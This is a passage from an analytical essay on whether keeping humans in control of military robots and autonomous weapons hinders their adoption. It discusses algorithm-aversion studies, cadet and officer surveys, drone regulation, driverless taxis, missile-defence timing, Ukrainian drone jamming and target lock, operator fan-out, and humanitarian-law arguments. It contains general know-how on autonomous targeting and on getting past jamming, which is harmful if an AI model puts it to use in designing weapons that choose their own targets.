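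Participants who had not yet seen the model perform were more confident in it than in human forecasts, so this result does not prove a fixed prejudice against machines, although it is often taken to. They disliked the model after seeing it fail, which is a problem for the acceptance of robots because any robot in regular use will fail in front of somebody. Participants were also more willing to choose the model over a stranger than over themselves. This evidence is weaker because it compares two separate experiments, but Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that aversion may be strongest in people whom the algorithm threatens to replace.

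The same researchers then looked for a remedy. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) they asked 288 people to predict school pupils' results in a maths test, with the help of a model that was wrong by 17.5 percentile points on average. When people had to take the model's predictions exactly as they were or do without them, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% did. A further experiment, with 816 people, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

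| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 points | 68% |
| Up to 5 points | 71% |
| Up to 10 points | 71% |

Letting people adjust the model's predictions by at most 2 points out of 100 gave them almost no control, but it was almost as effective at getting them to use the model as letting them adjust by up to 10. Those allowed up to 10 points changed the predictions by only 5 on average. People who could make adjustments also predicted better than those who had to use the model's predictions unchanged or not at all, because more of them relied on the model.

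Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, repeated the test with a new task, predicting how many bicycles people would hire in a given hour. The preregistered study had 280 participants. Of those who had to make the choice, 51.1% chose the model when they could not change it and 73.9% when they could adjust it slightly. Showing people how the model worked made little difference (63.9% against 60.2%, which could easily be chance), so explaining a machine may not be enough to win over sceptical users.

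If these results carry over to robots, some human control can speed up adoption, whereas the obstacle argument assumes that it slows adoption down. Soldiers may choose not to use a robot if their army removes every means of intervention.

Control that makes people willing to use a machine can also make the results worse. In the bicycle study, the model's average error was about 80, while that of people who could freely change its predictions was 100. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 people chose between advice from an algorithm and advice from an equally accurate human. Letting them monitor and adjust the advice raised the preference for the algorithm by 7 percentage points. But they were less likely to step in when the algorithm's recommendation was at its worst, so the final decisions became less accurate.

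Aversion is not universal either. Participants in that experiment chose the algorithm over the equally accurate human 66% of the time. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found across six experiments that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm. It is therefore too strong to claim that people in general insist on control whatever the machine can do. They seem to start out fairly trusting, lose trust in machines that make mistakes, and accept them again if given some control.

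All of this concerns forecasts and small sums of money. A weapon has no obvious equivalent of a two-point adjustment. The closest might be an abort button or the right to set the boundary of the search area.

### What soldiers think

Soldiers' attitudes matter more here than those of online survey respondents, and researchers have begun to measure them. *Artificial Intelligence and U.S. Military Cadets' Attitudes About Future War* (Lushenko and Sparrow, 2024) addresses a common assumption in research that young service members will trust AI in future wars. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), participants in that study and a later one by Lushenko trusted AI in theory but had a "conservative understanding" of how armed forces should use and oversee it.

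Kahn and colleagues studied cadets' decisions rather than their opinions. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, looked at pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to judge by the shape of the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, which was sometimes wrong, from what they believed was either an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

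Cadets failed to follow correct AI advice in 44.4% of the trials analysed and the public in 45.1%. Kahn and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Both groups followed wrong advice far less often, in 3.9% and 9.0% of trials. These results are weaker evidence that soldiers hold machines back than they first appear, because "failed to follow" only means that the person did not switch answers. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that a cadet might simply have been confident in the first answer. The 516 trials in the cadets' analysis are also about as many as all the easier rounds in which cadets got AI advice, so they probably include rounds where the first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to switch. The true rate of aversion could be much lower.

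In the same experiment, cadets changed their answers about equally often whether the advice came from an AI (6.5%) or a human (6.1%). They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5%) as when told that it was still in testing (4.6%). They were responding to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, not to whether it was an AI or a human. This is caution in the sense used above, and the right response to it is more testing.

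The cadets' opinions fit this. They were more excited about AI than the public and more convinced of its benefits, but also more worried about its dangers. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the public agreed.

Senior officers seem to reason in a similar way. In October 2023 Lushenko surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, from which the military draws many of its future commanders. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports that the officers were generally doubtful about teaming up with machines in an imagined war against a near-equal enemy. In a conjoint experiment, Lushenko showed them descriptions of AI systems with varying features and worked out how much each feature affected their trust. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports that trust rose when a system was precise, served non-lethal purposes, left some control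 with people and came under international oversight. The survey covered AI for strategic decisions rather than robots in the field, though Lushenko expects the attitudes to carry over.

Having some human control gave these officers a reason to accept the machine, as it did for the people adjusting forecasts. Surveys like this can show that people are reluctant and what affects their reluctance, but not whether it has kept any robots out of service.

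### Pilots and uncrewed aircraft

To tell whether human reluctance holds autonomous robots back, we need to look at decisions about actual equipment, and the best documented ones concern American military aviation. In *The Human Element in Robotic Warfare*, Scharre (2015) argued that one person could already command several aircraft at once, but that the "cultural presumption" of one person per aircraft was stalling the change. Cummings, who flew fighters for the US Navy, said more bluntly that many in the military accepted drones in a supporting role but saw them as a threat if they took the most prestigious jobs.

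Cummings cites the Navy's X-47, which was meant to become an autonomous fighter and bomber. It did well in many sea trials, yet the Navy then planned to use it as a flying fuel tanker. Cummings also cites the Air Force, which was considering restarting production of the crewed F-22 fighter. The F-22 cost $68,362 an hour to fly, while a Predator drone cost $3,679 and could do most of the same things apart from air-to-air combat.

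The X-47 is the stronger example, because the Navy gave it a lesser role even though it had passed many of its trials. The comparison of hourly costs is less convincing. A Predator is slow and an easy target for any enemy with a modern air force, so a general could prefer the F-22 without being sentimental about pilots. There was also a practical argument for keeping one person per aircraft, since Popular Science cites a NATO study in which operators' performance fell by half when they went from monitoring one drone to two.

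Culture probably did delay American drones by some years, but resistance to them was never uniform. By about 2011 the Air Force was training more drone operators each year than fighter and bomber pilots combined, which a service determined to protect its pilots' role would have been unlikely to do. That resistance has shrunk since, judging by the Pentagon's plans for a command devoted to autonomous warfare.

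### Other reasons for slow deployment

American military ground vehicles have been slow to become autonomous even with political support, which suggests that reluctance isn't the main thing holding robots back. Congress had called for at least a third of these vehicles to be unmanned by 2015, and a senior Pentagon official set up a task force to take "maximum practical advantage" of autonomy. Two years after that deadline, Cummings found very little progress. Most ground robots were still under remote control because they weren't ready to operate on their own.

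One reason is that perception is difficult. A robot needs an up-to-date model of its surroundings before it can decide anything, and building one is especially hard off-road and under fire. An error may be fatal when the robot is a vehicle that weighs several tonnes.

A second and possibly bigger reason is that autonomous systems are hard to test. The US Air Force's 2010 report *Technology Horizons*, quoted in Popular Science, said that they were relatively easy to develop but much harder to verify. It called the lack of methods for certifying them the "single greatest technical barrier" to getting their benefits. Flight tests are expensive and cover few situations. Simulations cover many, but may still miss the one that matters. Systems that learn are even harder to verify, because they may have changed since they were tested.

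Accidents supported the testers' case. In 2007 an automated anti-aircraft cannon at a South African exercise seemed to jam, then swung round and fired all 500 of its rounds, killing nine soldiers. The same year the US Army sent armed ground robots called SWORDS to Iraq and quickly withdrew them. A story spread that one had aimed at friendly troops, though the manufacturer said the robots' malfunctions had never endangered anyone.

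Money and procurement also contributed to the slow progress. Cummings calculated that aerospace and defence companies spent only about 15% as much on research as information and communication companies did, and that the car industry spent three times as much as defence. Engineers moved to the better-funded industries, and in 2015 Uber hired 40 roboticists from a single university centre. The funding gap has probably narrowed with the recent rush into military drones, so it explains slow progress in the 2010s better than it explains the present situation.

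Liability also gives officers and companies a reason to keep a person involved in a robot's decisions, even if they have nothing against machines. An officer who sends out a robot that kills the wrong people may lose their career, and a company may lose its licence or investors. Keeping a person involved is sensible if that person can do something useful, but otherwise it is only self-protection.

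A defender of the obstacle argument could reasonably reply that reluctance may contribute to these other causes. If air forces prefer crewed aircraft, they spend little on autonomous ones, so perception stays poor and testing methods stay primitive. Cummings partly supports this, noting that autonomous systems had to compete with crewed fighters for research money. But reluctance can't fully explain the slow progress, because driverless cars had plenty of money and enthusiasts and still took far longer than their makers expected.

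### Weapons that people let fire by themselves

The use of automatic defensive weapons is evidence against the view that human reluctance holds autonomous robots back. The US Navy has had the Phalanx gun on its ships since 1980. A land version called C-RAM later protected bases in Iraq and Afghanistan from rockets and mortars and shot down about 70% of them, according to Popular Science. A soldier could override it, but might have as little as half a second to decide and act. The Patriot air-defence system was almost entirely automated by 2003, when it shot down two friendly aircraft in Iraq. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *The Air Force Wants You to Trust Robots* thought that its crews had trusted it too much.

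The officers who accepted these weapons belonged to the same services, and often the same generation, as those who resisted autonomous bombers. If a general unwillingness to give up control were decisive, it should have stopped the guns as well. Officers gave up control of the guns because a person clearly could not do the job in time and the task was narrow, with targets that were nearly always missiles or shells.

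This rules out a blanket reluctance, but not every kind. Nobody's career depended on aiming at mortar shells by hand, so the guns are little evidence about the effect of professional culture. They also mostly shoot at objects, so someone who morally objects to machines that kill people can consistently accept them. Their use does suggest that people who dislike delegating to machines will do it anyway when they would otherwise be hit by a missile.

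### Drones beyond the operator's sight

Civilian robots allow a clearer comparison, because regulators wrote the demand for human control into rules and later began to remove it. Around 2011 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, kept military drones well away from commercial flights at home. In 2016 it allowed small commercial drones to fly but required their operators to keep them in sight, unless the agency granted a waiver. Without a waiver, a drone that could have inspected 50 miles of power line on its own had to stay within view of someone on the ground.

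The rule made human control an obstacle, but it did not come from a dislike of delegating. Pilots of crewed aircraft have to look out for other traffic and avoid it. A drone has no pilot on board, so its operator had to keep watch instead. When Popular Science visited, Air Force engineers were already testing software for this purpose, and they expected it to be ready by 2015.

The replacement that the FAA proposed in August 2025 would let companies routinely fly drones beyond the operator's sight. Companies would need a permit or certificate, their drones would have to stay clear of other aircraft with help from automated traffic services, and named staff would oversee flights without steering them. Once the FAA thought that technology could watch the aircraft, it proposed that people run the operation instead.

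Companies that won individual approvals before then, such as Wing and Zipline, could deliver goods much further than anyone can see, so relaxing the requirement clearly widened what drones did. Its effect on safety is harder to judge, because the approved companies had already persuaded the FAA that they were safe, and their record may not predict everyone else's. A general proposal also came a decade after the avoidance software was expected. Part of that delay was engineering and part was probably the ordinary slowness of rule-making, which is a different fault from reluctance but affects a drone company in much the same way.

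### Driverless taxis and their remote staff

In 2015 Scharre used self-driving cars to illustrate human reluctance. Human drivers were killing more than 30,000 people a year in the United States, while self-driving cars had covered nearly 700,000 miles without an accident, yet people were adopting them cautiously. Scharre argued that people dwell on the few cases in which the machine would fail and a human would not, even if the machine would save thousands of lives overall.

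The psychology is plausible, but the figures didn't support the conclusion, and caution was the correct response to them. Americans drive roughly 100 million miles for each death on the road, so 700,000 miles without an accident was far too few to show whether the cars would save lives. The test cars also had safety drivers who could take over.

Later events in Arizona also suggest that human reluctance was not the main cause of delay. The state welcomed driverless cars with very light rules, but Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's car project, did not open a service without drivers to the general public there until October 2020. Only its own engineers were holding it back, because they were not yet satisfied.

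By the spring of 2025, Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week without a driver. Its researchers compared its first 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities, and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. The difference is too large to dismiss, even though Waymo did the study itself and serious crashes are rare enough to leave a wide margin of error.

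These figures, however, come from cars that have remote human support. When a Waymo car meets something it can't interpret, it can send a question to remote staff, who answer or suggest a path while the car continues to drive itself. The safety record is therefore good evidence that nobody needs to sit at the wheel, but it provides no evidence about how safe the cars would be without remote staff.

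One failure badly hurt Cruise, a rival owned mainly by General Motors. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits within weeks, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. This resembles the experiments in which people abandoned a model after seeing it err. But regulators also accused Cruise of withholding information about the dragging, and any company that did that would lose their trust, whatever it sold.

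The clearest case of human control getting in the way came in December 2025, when a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dead light as a four-way stop, and they crossed thousands of junctions that way. But sometimes they first sent a request for confirmation to remote staff, and so many requests arrived at once that the answers came late and cars stood still in the road. Waymo said it had introduced these checks out of caution when its fleet was small. The cars could do this one task without help, and the company's requirement for human confirmation caused the blockage. Waymo's remedy was to change when the cars must request confirmation, while keeping the remote staff.

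## What human control costs in time, communications and staff

Waymo's cars stood still because people's answers arrived late. Armed forces face the same delay but have far less time to spare. An enemy can also cut the radio link between a person and a robot, and every robot that needs attention takes up staff time. How much these problems matter depends on what the person is doing. Steering a drone takes a continuous video link and a trained pilot, while choosing its target may need both for only a few seconds.

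### Seconds against a missile, minutes for a planned strike

A ship's radar might first detect a wave-skimming missile 20 km away, because the curve of the earth hides it until then. If the missile flies straight at the ship at 300 metres per second, a little slower than sound, the crew has about 67 seconds before it arrives. At 900 metres per second, they have about 22 seconds.

The crew can't use all of this time to decide. The radar needs several seconds to confirm the track, and the gun or interceptor then has to aim, fire and reach the missile far enough away that its fragments miss the ship. These times differ between ships. We assume that they add up to 15 seconds, and that a person needs another 10 to look at the display, judge the threat and approve the shot.

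| First detected at | Missile speed | Warning | Left for deciding | Approvals one person can give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 km | 300 m/s | 67 s | 52 s | 5 |
| 20 km | 900 m/s | 22 s | 7 s | 0 |
| 10 km | 300 m/s | 33 s | 18 s | 1 |
| 10 km | 900 m/s | 11 s | None | 0 |

On these assumptions, individual approval becomes impossible when a missile detected at 20 km flies faster than 800 metres per second, because it leaves less than the 25 seconds needed. Slower missiles also make it impossible if enough arrive at once. One officer could approve shots at five missiles arriving together at 300 metres per second, but not at a sixth. A second officer would solve that problem, but extra officers would not help against a single fast missile. If the fast missile is detected only at 10 km, removing the person would not help either, because even an automatic defence would be too late.

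Better equipment can give the crew more time. If an aircraft's radar detected the fast missile at 40 km, the crew would have 44 seconds of warning, 29 of them for deciding. A clearer display might cut approval to five seconds, just within the seven available at 20 km. But an officer with five seconds and one symbol on a screen may be doing little more than pressing "approve" whenever a light comes on. Navies accepted that, with the automatic guns, the useful human decision comes earlier, when the crew decides whether to switch on automatic mode.

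Soldiers in trenches now have a similar problem. If they spot a small attack drone 500 metres away flying towards them at 100 km/h, it arrives in 18 seconds. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules for drones, is planning sentry drones that would take off by themselves when they detect an attacker and ram it or explode nearby, according to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*.

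A planned strike on a fixed target, by contrast, leaves time for human approval. An operator of the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range attack drone, told CSIS that each mission usually came with a plan of 15 to 20 pages, which set out the flight minute by minute and included satellite images and details of air defences. One target was more than 1,250 km away. At 200 km/h, a plausible speed for a propeller drone, that flight would take over six hours. If a commander delayed the launch by ten minutes to think about the approval, the mission would be less than 3% longer, and a target such as an oil refinery would not move in that time.

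Most attacks near the front fall between these extremes. Oleksandr Pivnenko, who commands Ukraine's National Guard, wrote in Ukrinform's *Три хвилини на ціль* (2026) that the time between detecting a target and hitting it was shrinking to a few minutes. If that time is three minutes, a person who spends 20 seconds checking the target uses a ninth of it. Some vehicles will reach cover in those 20 seconds, but a person can still approve attacks in the time available.

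### How jamming cuts the link

The most common attack drones in Ukraine are small first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers by radio while watching the picture from the drone's camera. A jammer blocks the pilot's commands by broadcasting a powerful signal on the same frequencies. According to CSIS, Russian forces protect valuable objects such as tanks with portable jammers that have a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so the link fails during the drone's final approach. They also use larger jammers with their own generators to cover much wider areas.

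Russian jamming, hills and buildings all block radio signals, and Ukraine's own jammers often interfere with its drones. Signals can also arrive two or three seconds late. In that time a lorry driving at 60 km/h moves 33 to 50 metres, so a pilot steering by the screen is aiming for a place the lorry has already left.

Onboard guidance lets the drone finish the attack without the link:

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and finds a target on the screen.
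2. The pilot flips a switch to mark the target, and software begins to track it from one camera image to the next.
3. A second program controls the flight and steers the drone towards whatever the first is tracking.
4. If the link survives, the pilot may still be able to adjust the aim slightly. If it fails, the drone continues.

The Fourth Law's module for this is a camera and a small computer, and costs about $50 to $100. In combat, target-recognition software can lock on from about 1 km on average, well outside a 300-metre jamming bubble. At 100 km/h, a drone covers those 300 metres in about 11 seconds. The pilot has already chosen the target, and loses only the ability to correct or cancel the attack during those seconds.

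Jamming earlier in the flight needs other solutions. With VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian targeting system, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it leaves the jammed area. Jammers can also block satellite navigation. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* explains how some drones that rely on it can work out their position by comparing the view from a downward-facing camera with stored satellite images. They can recognise a crossroads, for example, and carry on from there. Neither method requires the drone to choose what to attack.

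### Hit rates with and without guidance

The most quoted figures come from CSIS, which interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It reports that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful attacks from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, and that crews could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine. Several interviewees from different organisations agreed on the success rates. The drone counts are consistent with these rates, since a 12% success rate means about eight attempts per success and a 75% rate means between one and two.

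Other estimates suggest a smaller gain. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most FPV units hit their targets 30–50% of the time and new pilots as little as 10%, and predicted a rate of about 80% for AI-operated drones, according to The Christian Science Monitor. The journalist David Hambling reported that developers claimed an 80% hit rate, but that front-line commanders had mixed results and human pilots remained superior, according to a summary in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes* (2025). Hambling also reported that jamming brought down at least half of FPV drones before they reached the target.

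All these numbers are estimates by people who use, buy or sell drones. Nobody in these accounts had the same pilots attack similar targets with and without guidance, and crews may well save their guided drones for promising targets. The benefit also depends on the pilot. CSIS puts the success rate of highly skilled operators at 30–50%, so reaching 70–80% would roughly double it. A novice gains much more, and needs between half an hour and a day to learn the system. "Success" is also loosely defined, because the software usually hits a tank somewhere but can't reliably hit its weakest point.

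Still, pilots who have tried the guidance against distant targets say it makes a large difference. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot who goes by Mex recalled an attack from 20 km away on what looked like a Russian tank: "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it."

In the systems behind these figures, a person still confirms the target. The figures therefore measure how much hit rates improve when a person no longer has to steer by radio. They provide no evidence that hit rates would rise further if the software also chose the target. People who cite them as the effect of human control in general are combining two different decisions, who steers and who chooses the target.

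### The state of use in 2026

In 2024, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-guided drones, equal to about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS paper, estimated that the armed forces wanted at least half of the drones they bought in 2025 to have AI guidance, according to Breaking Defense (2025).

Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst in an unmanned systems regiment, told Business Insider that many Ukrainian drones had "target lock" by 2026. One of them is the Hornet, a mid-range attack drone that communicates with its operator through a Starlink terminal. Steep dives can turn the antenna away from the satellite and break the connection, so target lock is useful even without jamming. He added that all the systems on the battlefield still largely had a human in the loop, according to UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати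 ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relayed the interview.

Nick Brown, a weapons expert at the defence publisher Janes, said Ukraine could launch hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away and let AI direct them onto military targets as they found them (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If crews use the Hornet this way, they choose the area and the software chooses the vehicle, which makes it an autonomous weapon under both the American and the Red Cross definitions. Brown's account is compatible with Zhluktenko's if crews keep the satellite link on only some missions, but Brown described what Ukraine can do, while Zhluktenko described what it mostly does. The Russian drone that hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 may also have chosen its exact target.

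Losing the link matters more as the distance grows, because a pilot has just seen the target before an 11-second gap, while nobody has seen it recently after a flight of an hour or two. A specialist interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warned that an error on the way could make a drone sent 200 km by itself a danger to friendly forces or civilians. The specialist expected operators to remain necessary in the medium term.

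### Keeping the pilot with a cable

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without added autonomy. The drone unwinds a cable thinner than fishing line as it flies, and the cable carries the pilot's commands and a very clear video picture, so there is no radio link to jam. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in August 2024, against Ukrainian troops in its Kursk region who depended on a single supply road. Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine* reports that the drones helped make the Ukrainian position untenable, and that Ukraine lost 25% more vehicles than Russia there before withdrawing in March 2025.

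Ukraine then adopted the idea. The state purchasing agency delivered 374,000 fibre-optic drones in 2025, and by April 2026 the military had received additional drones equal to more than 92% of that number, according to *Defense Ministry updates procurement mechanism for fiber-optic drones* (2026). Fibre-optic models have grown from about a fifth to 70% of the drones in use in the National Guard, according to Vivdych's *20% to 70%* (2026).

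These numbers count against the claim that jamming forces armies to give up human control. Two armies under heavy jamming could choose between software that finishes the attack without the pilot and a cable that keeps the pilot in control, and both bought huge numbers of cables. They presumably chose cables because they worked, rather than out of concern for human control.

The cable can snag or become visible, as DW's *Fiber-optic drones new twist to Russia's war in Ukraine* (2025) notes, and it leads back to the operator. It also limits the drone's range. Even a Ukrainian model designed for long range reaches only about 40 km, so a cable can't replace a Hornet's satellite link or guide a Lyutyi to a refinery. Fibre has also become expensive, partly because AI data centres need so much of it. According to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Faces Optical Fiber Shortage*, the drone maker VYRIY saw the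 price rise from about $4 to $29 per kilometre in less than three months. That raised the cost of fibre for a 20 km flight from $80 to $580, while The Fourth Law's guidance module costs at most $100.

Some of the burden comes from poor standardisation. Crews often carry three to five ground stations to the front because different makers' drones need different controls. In April 2026 the defence ministry announced trials of a standard station (Verzun, 2026, *Ukraine to simplify use of fiber-optic drones on front line*). Even with a better station, each of these drones will still need a pilot for its whole flight.

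### How many robots one person can handle

Taking soldiers off the battlefield doesn't necessarily reduce the number an operation needs. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. CSIS notes that people still operated the machines manually from a distance. Fighting this way saves lives, but it saves little labour for Ukraine's army, which is short of people.

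To save labour, one person has to manage several robots. Michael Goodrich, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, set out the two quantities that matter at a 2004 workshop, which the National Research Council's *Interfaces for Ground and Air Military Robots* (2005) summarises. Neglect time is how long an operator can ignore a robot before it performs unacceptably. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to restore its performance. The number of robots that one person can handle is called the fan-out, and the usual formula for it is:

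**fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1**

Suppose a robot can work alone for 300 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. While it works alone, the operator has time to give ten other robots 30 seconds each, for a total of 11 robots.

Robots may also have to wait for the operator to notice that they need help or to work out what they have been doing. Later versions of the formula add this waiting time to the interaction time. If each robot waits 30 seconds, the fan-out is 300 ÷ (30 + 30) + 1 = 6, so the delay nearly halves the number of robots. The correction is rough because it counts all waiting as lost capacity, even when the operator was busy with another robot.

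Designers can improve any of the three quantities:

| Change | Neglect time | Interaction time | Waiting time | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 300 s | 30 s | 30 s | 6 |
| Alerts that cut the wait | 300 s | 30 s | 10 s | 8 |
| Simpler controls as well | 300 s | 15 s | 10 s | 13 |
| A robot that works alone for twice as long as well | 600 s | 15 s | 10 s | 25 |

Goodrich's experiments with small aircraft show that a slower control can be better if it lets the operator look away. A joystick took 1.44 seconds per command, and a touch-style display on a handheld computer took 2.62. But the joystick had to be held continuously, while the display kept the aircraft on its last command until the operator changed it. Being able to look away matters more when the operator has other aircraft to look after.

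### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that robots need help one at a time, but they often need it together, since one jammer or a sudden fog may affect them all. If all 11 robots in the example called for help at once, the last would wait 300 seconds. San Francisco's power cut caused a similar surge in requests to Waymo's remote staff. A unit therefore needs enough people to handle such surges, and most of them will have little to do the rest of the time.

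The formula also treats all interactions alike. According to the National Research Council summary, mixed and complex tasks shorten neglect time, and switching between robots takes effort. A target decision may take far longer than a route correction. With two minutes per interaction and 300 seconds between them, one person can handle only three robots. But a robot may patrol for two hours before it finds anything worth attacking. If it needs its operator only then, the same formula gives 61 robots. Requiring human approval for each attack therefore takes little of the operator's time when attacks are rare and software can handle everything else.

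Fan-out also does not measure the quality of the operator's decisions. An operator controlling the calculated maximum number of robots has no spare time, and overloaded operators make mistakes.

Finally, many of the people a robot needs do not control it. In the workshop's example, experimental American ground vehicles operated by themselves about 88% of the time, which by the formula would let one person handle about eight. Yet soldiers who tested a robot controller in Afghanistan needed at least two people per robot, one to control it and one to watch for danger. Search teams used two observers per robot because interpreting the pictures was harder than driving, and robots that explored abandoned mines had nine operators each. These robots were different from the experimental vehicles, and all the figures are more than 20 years old, but a soldier probably still needs to watch for danger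 while a colleague looks at a screen.

### Trials of one person directing a swarm

An operator gives orders to a swarm as a group. The operator might mark a building and tell the swarm to surround it, and software then decides which robot goes where. Interaction time therefore depends on the number of orders rather than the number of robots.

One person can direct many drones at once, at least in exercises. In August 2015 the US Naval Postgraduate School flew 50 small fixed-wing aircraft at once under a single operator. In 2021, in the last exercise of the American research programme OFFSET, one person directed 130 real drones and 30 simulated ones around a mock town, according to Raytheon, which built the interface. The operator saw the town in virtual reality and assigned tasks to groups of drones. Researchers at Oregon State University used body sensors to estimate a swarm commander's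 workload in the same programme, and found that it only occasionally exceeded their threshold for overload.

The ratio of 130 robots to one commander understates the human work involved. Other people launched the robots, recovered them and changed their batteries. The robots carried no live weapons, so the commander did not have to judge whether anyone they found was a lawful target. If each of the 130 robots had found a possible target within the same ten minutes, the commander would have had less than five seconds, on average, for each decision.

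Swarms in combat have been much smaller. In March 2025 CSIS found only small experiments in Ukraine, and none in which drones truly coordinated their decisions. Six months later the Wall Street Journal reported that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, usually with three drones. A crew of three did work that would otherwise have taken nine. That is very valuable to an army short of soldiers, but the reduction is far smaller than if one person could command a hundred attack drones.

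### Which tasks lose most

| Task | Loss from keeping a person | What better design can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each shot at fast missiles or large salvos | Possibly the ship | Detect missiles earlier; very little against the fastest |
| Steering the last few hundred metres under jamming | Perhaps half or more of the hits | Remove most of the loss with target lock or a cable |
| Choosing one drone's target while the link works | Some seconds | Show the target more clearly |
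| Approving a planned strike on a fixed target | Almost nothing | Little is needed |
| Approving each moving target beyond reliable communications | Most of the mission | Provide more robust links, where the enemy can't cut them |
| Directing a large group of robots | Little for movement, much for frequent attacks | Group orders, alerts and common controls |

Hepworth and colleagues object that meaningful human control assumes a robot with little autonomy and a person who micromanages it. They are partly right, because micromanagement is the greatest burden of human control in Ukraine, where steering by radio wastes drones and ties each of them to a pilot. But target lock removes much of that burden and still leaves the choice of target to a person, so the burden of micromanagement doesn't justify giving up that choice.

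The choice itself is difficult for a person to make in two situations. Fast missiles leave no time for it, though a ship's defences mostly shoot at objects that nobody would want to spare. When the targets are vehicles moving far behind the front, there may be plenty of time but no communications link. This second case is harder because military and civilian lorries use the same roads, and the drone has to tell them apart without anyone being able to check its sensor data.

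## The case for human control as a required safeguard

If an army let drones choose which vehicles to attack far behind the front, it could carry out missions it now has to give up. Supporters of required human control think it should usually give them up anyway. They cite the law, the need for somebody to answer for deaths, the value of being able to spare an enemy, and the danger that one fault will repeat across many machines. These arguments call for different amounts of control, and only the one about sparing an enemy clearly needs a person who can step in during each attack.

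### The legal argument

The argument from international humanitarian law has three premises:

1. The duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution fall on people.
2. People can meet these duties only by judging the circumstances at the time of the attack.
3. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon doesn't know those circumstances, because the exact target, time and place depend on what the weapon's sensors later detect.

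If all three are true, people may use such weapons only while they keep enough control to make the judgement themselves.

Few lawyers dispute that the duties fall on people. According to the Raoul Wallenberg Institute's *Accountability for Autonomous Lethality*, these are the people who plan, authorise and execute an operation.

The claim about timing depends mainly on proportionality. A program can be trained to recognise a tank, but proportionality also requires an estimate of military advantage, which cameras cannot measure. Suppose enemy tanks are about to cross a bridge on Monday, and destroying the bridge would save a town. By Tuesday the tanks have crossed, and the bridge carries mostly refugees. A drone might count the people on the bridge correctly on both days, but the bridge's military value depends on where the tanks are and what the commander intends to do next. The Lieber Institute's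 *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* adds the duty to cancel an attack when circumstances change. It argues that having a machine make such judgements calls the assumptions behind the law into question.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that a commander can judge an attack before the weapon is launched. A gun crew cannot recall a shell, and a cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a target that staff officers approved the day before. An article in War on the Rocks places the accountable human decision at the authorisation of force, before the weapon is deployed. The 1977 treaty that sets out the duty of precaution gives this view some support. It requires attackers to stop if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive, but it does not specify to whom this must become apparent or require anyone to be watching.

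The comparison with a cruise missile is imperfect, because the missile's planners know what it will hit, while the planners of a drone that hunts for vehicles know only a description of its targets. Even so, Scharre thought in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that armed forces could probably already use autonomous weapons lawfully against military vehicles or under the sea if no civilians were present and the weapons were tightly restricted in space and time.

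The legal argument therefore counts against weapons that stay active for longer, or search more widely, than anyone's judgement can cover. It doesn't show that a person has to approve each strike. Even Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), who want human control to be required, concede in *Programmed to Obey* that it is hard to find a rule of IHL that explicitly demands it. They turn to the Martens clause, a provision more than a century old that applies "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" to cases that treaties don't cover.

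As a precedent, Shany and Shereshevsky cite the ICRC's 2009 argument from general principles that soldiers must use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets. Important states rejected that argument. Shany and Shereshevsky find more support in human rights law. The UN Human Rights Committee has written that weapons without human compassion and judgement raise difficult questions about the right to life, though that falls well short of a prohibition.

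A new rule could reduce the judgement needed at the time of attack. The ICRC (2026) wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, whose status doesn't depend on how someone is using them at that moment.

### Who answers for a machine's mistake

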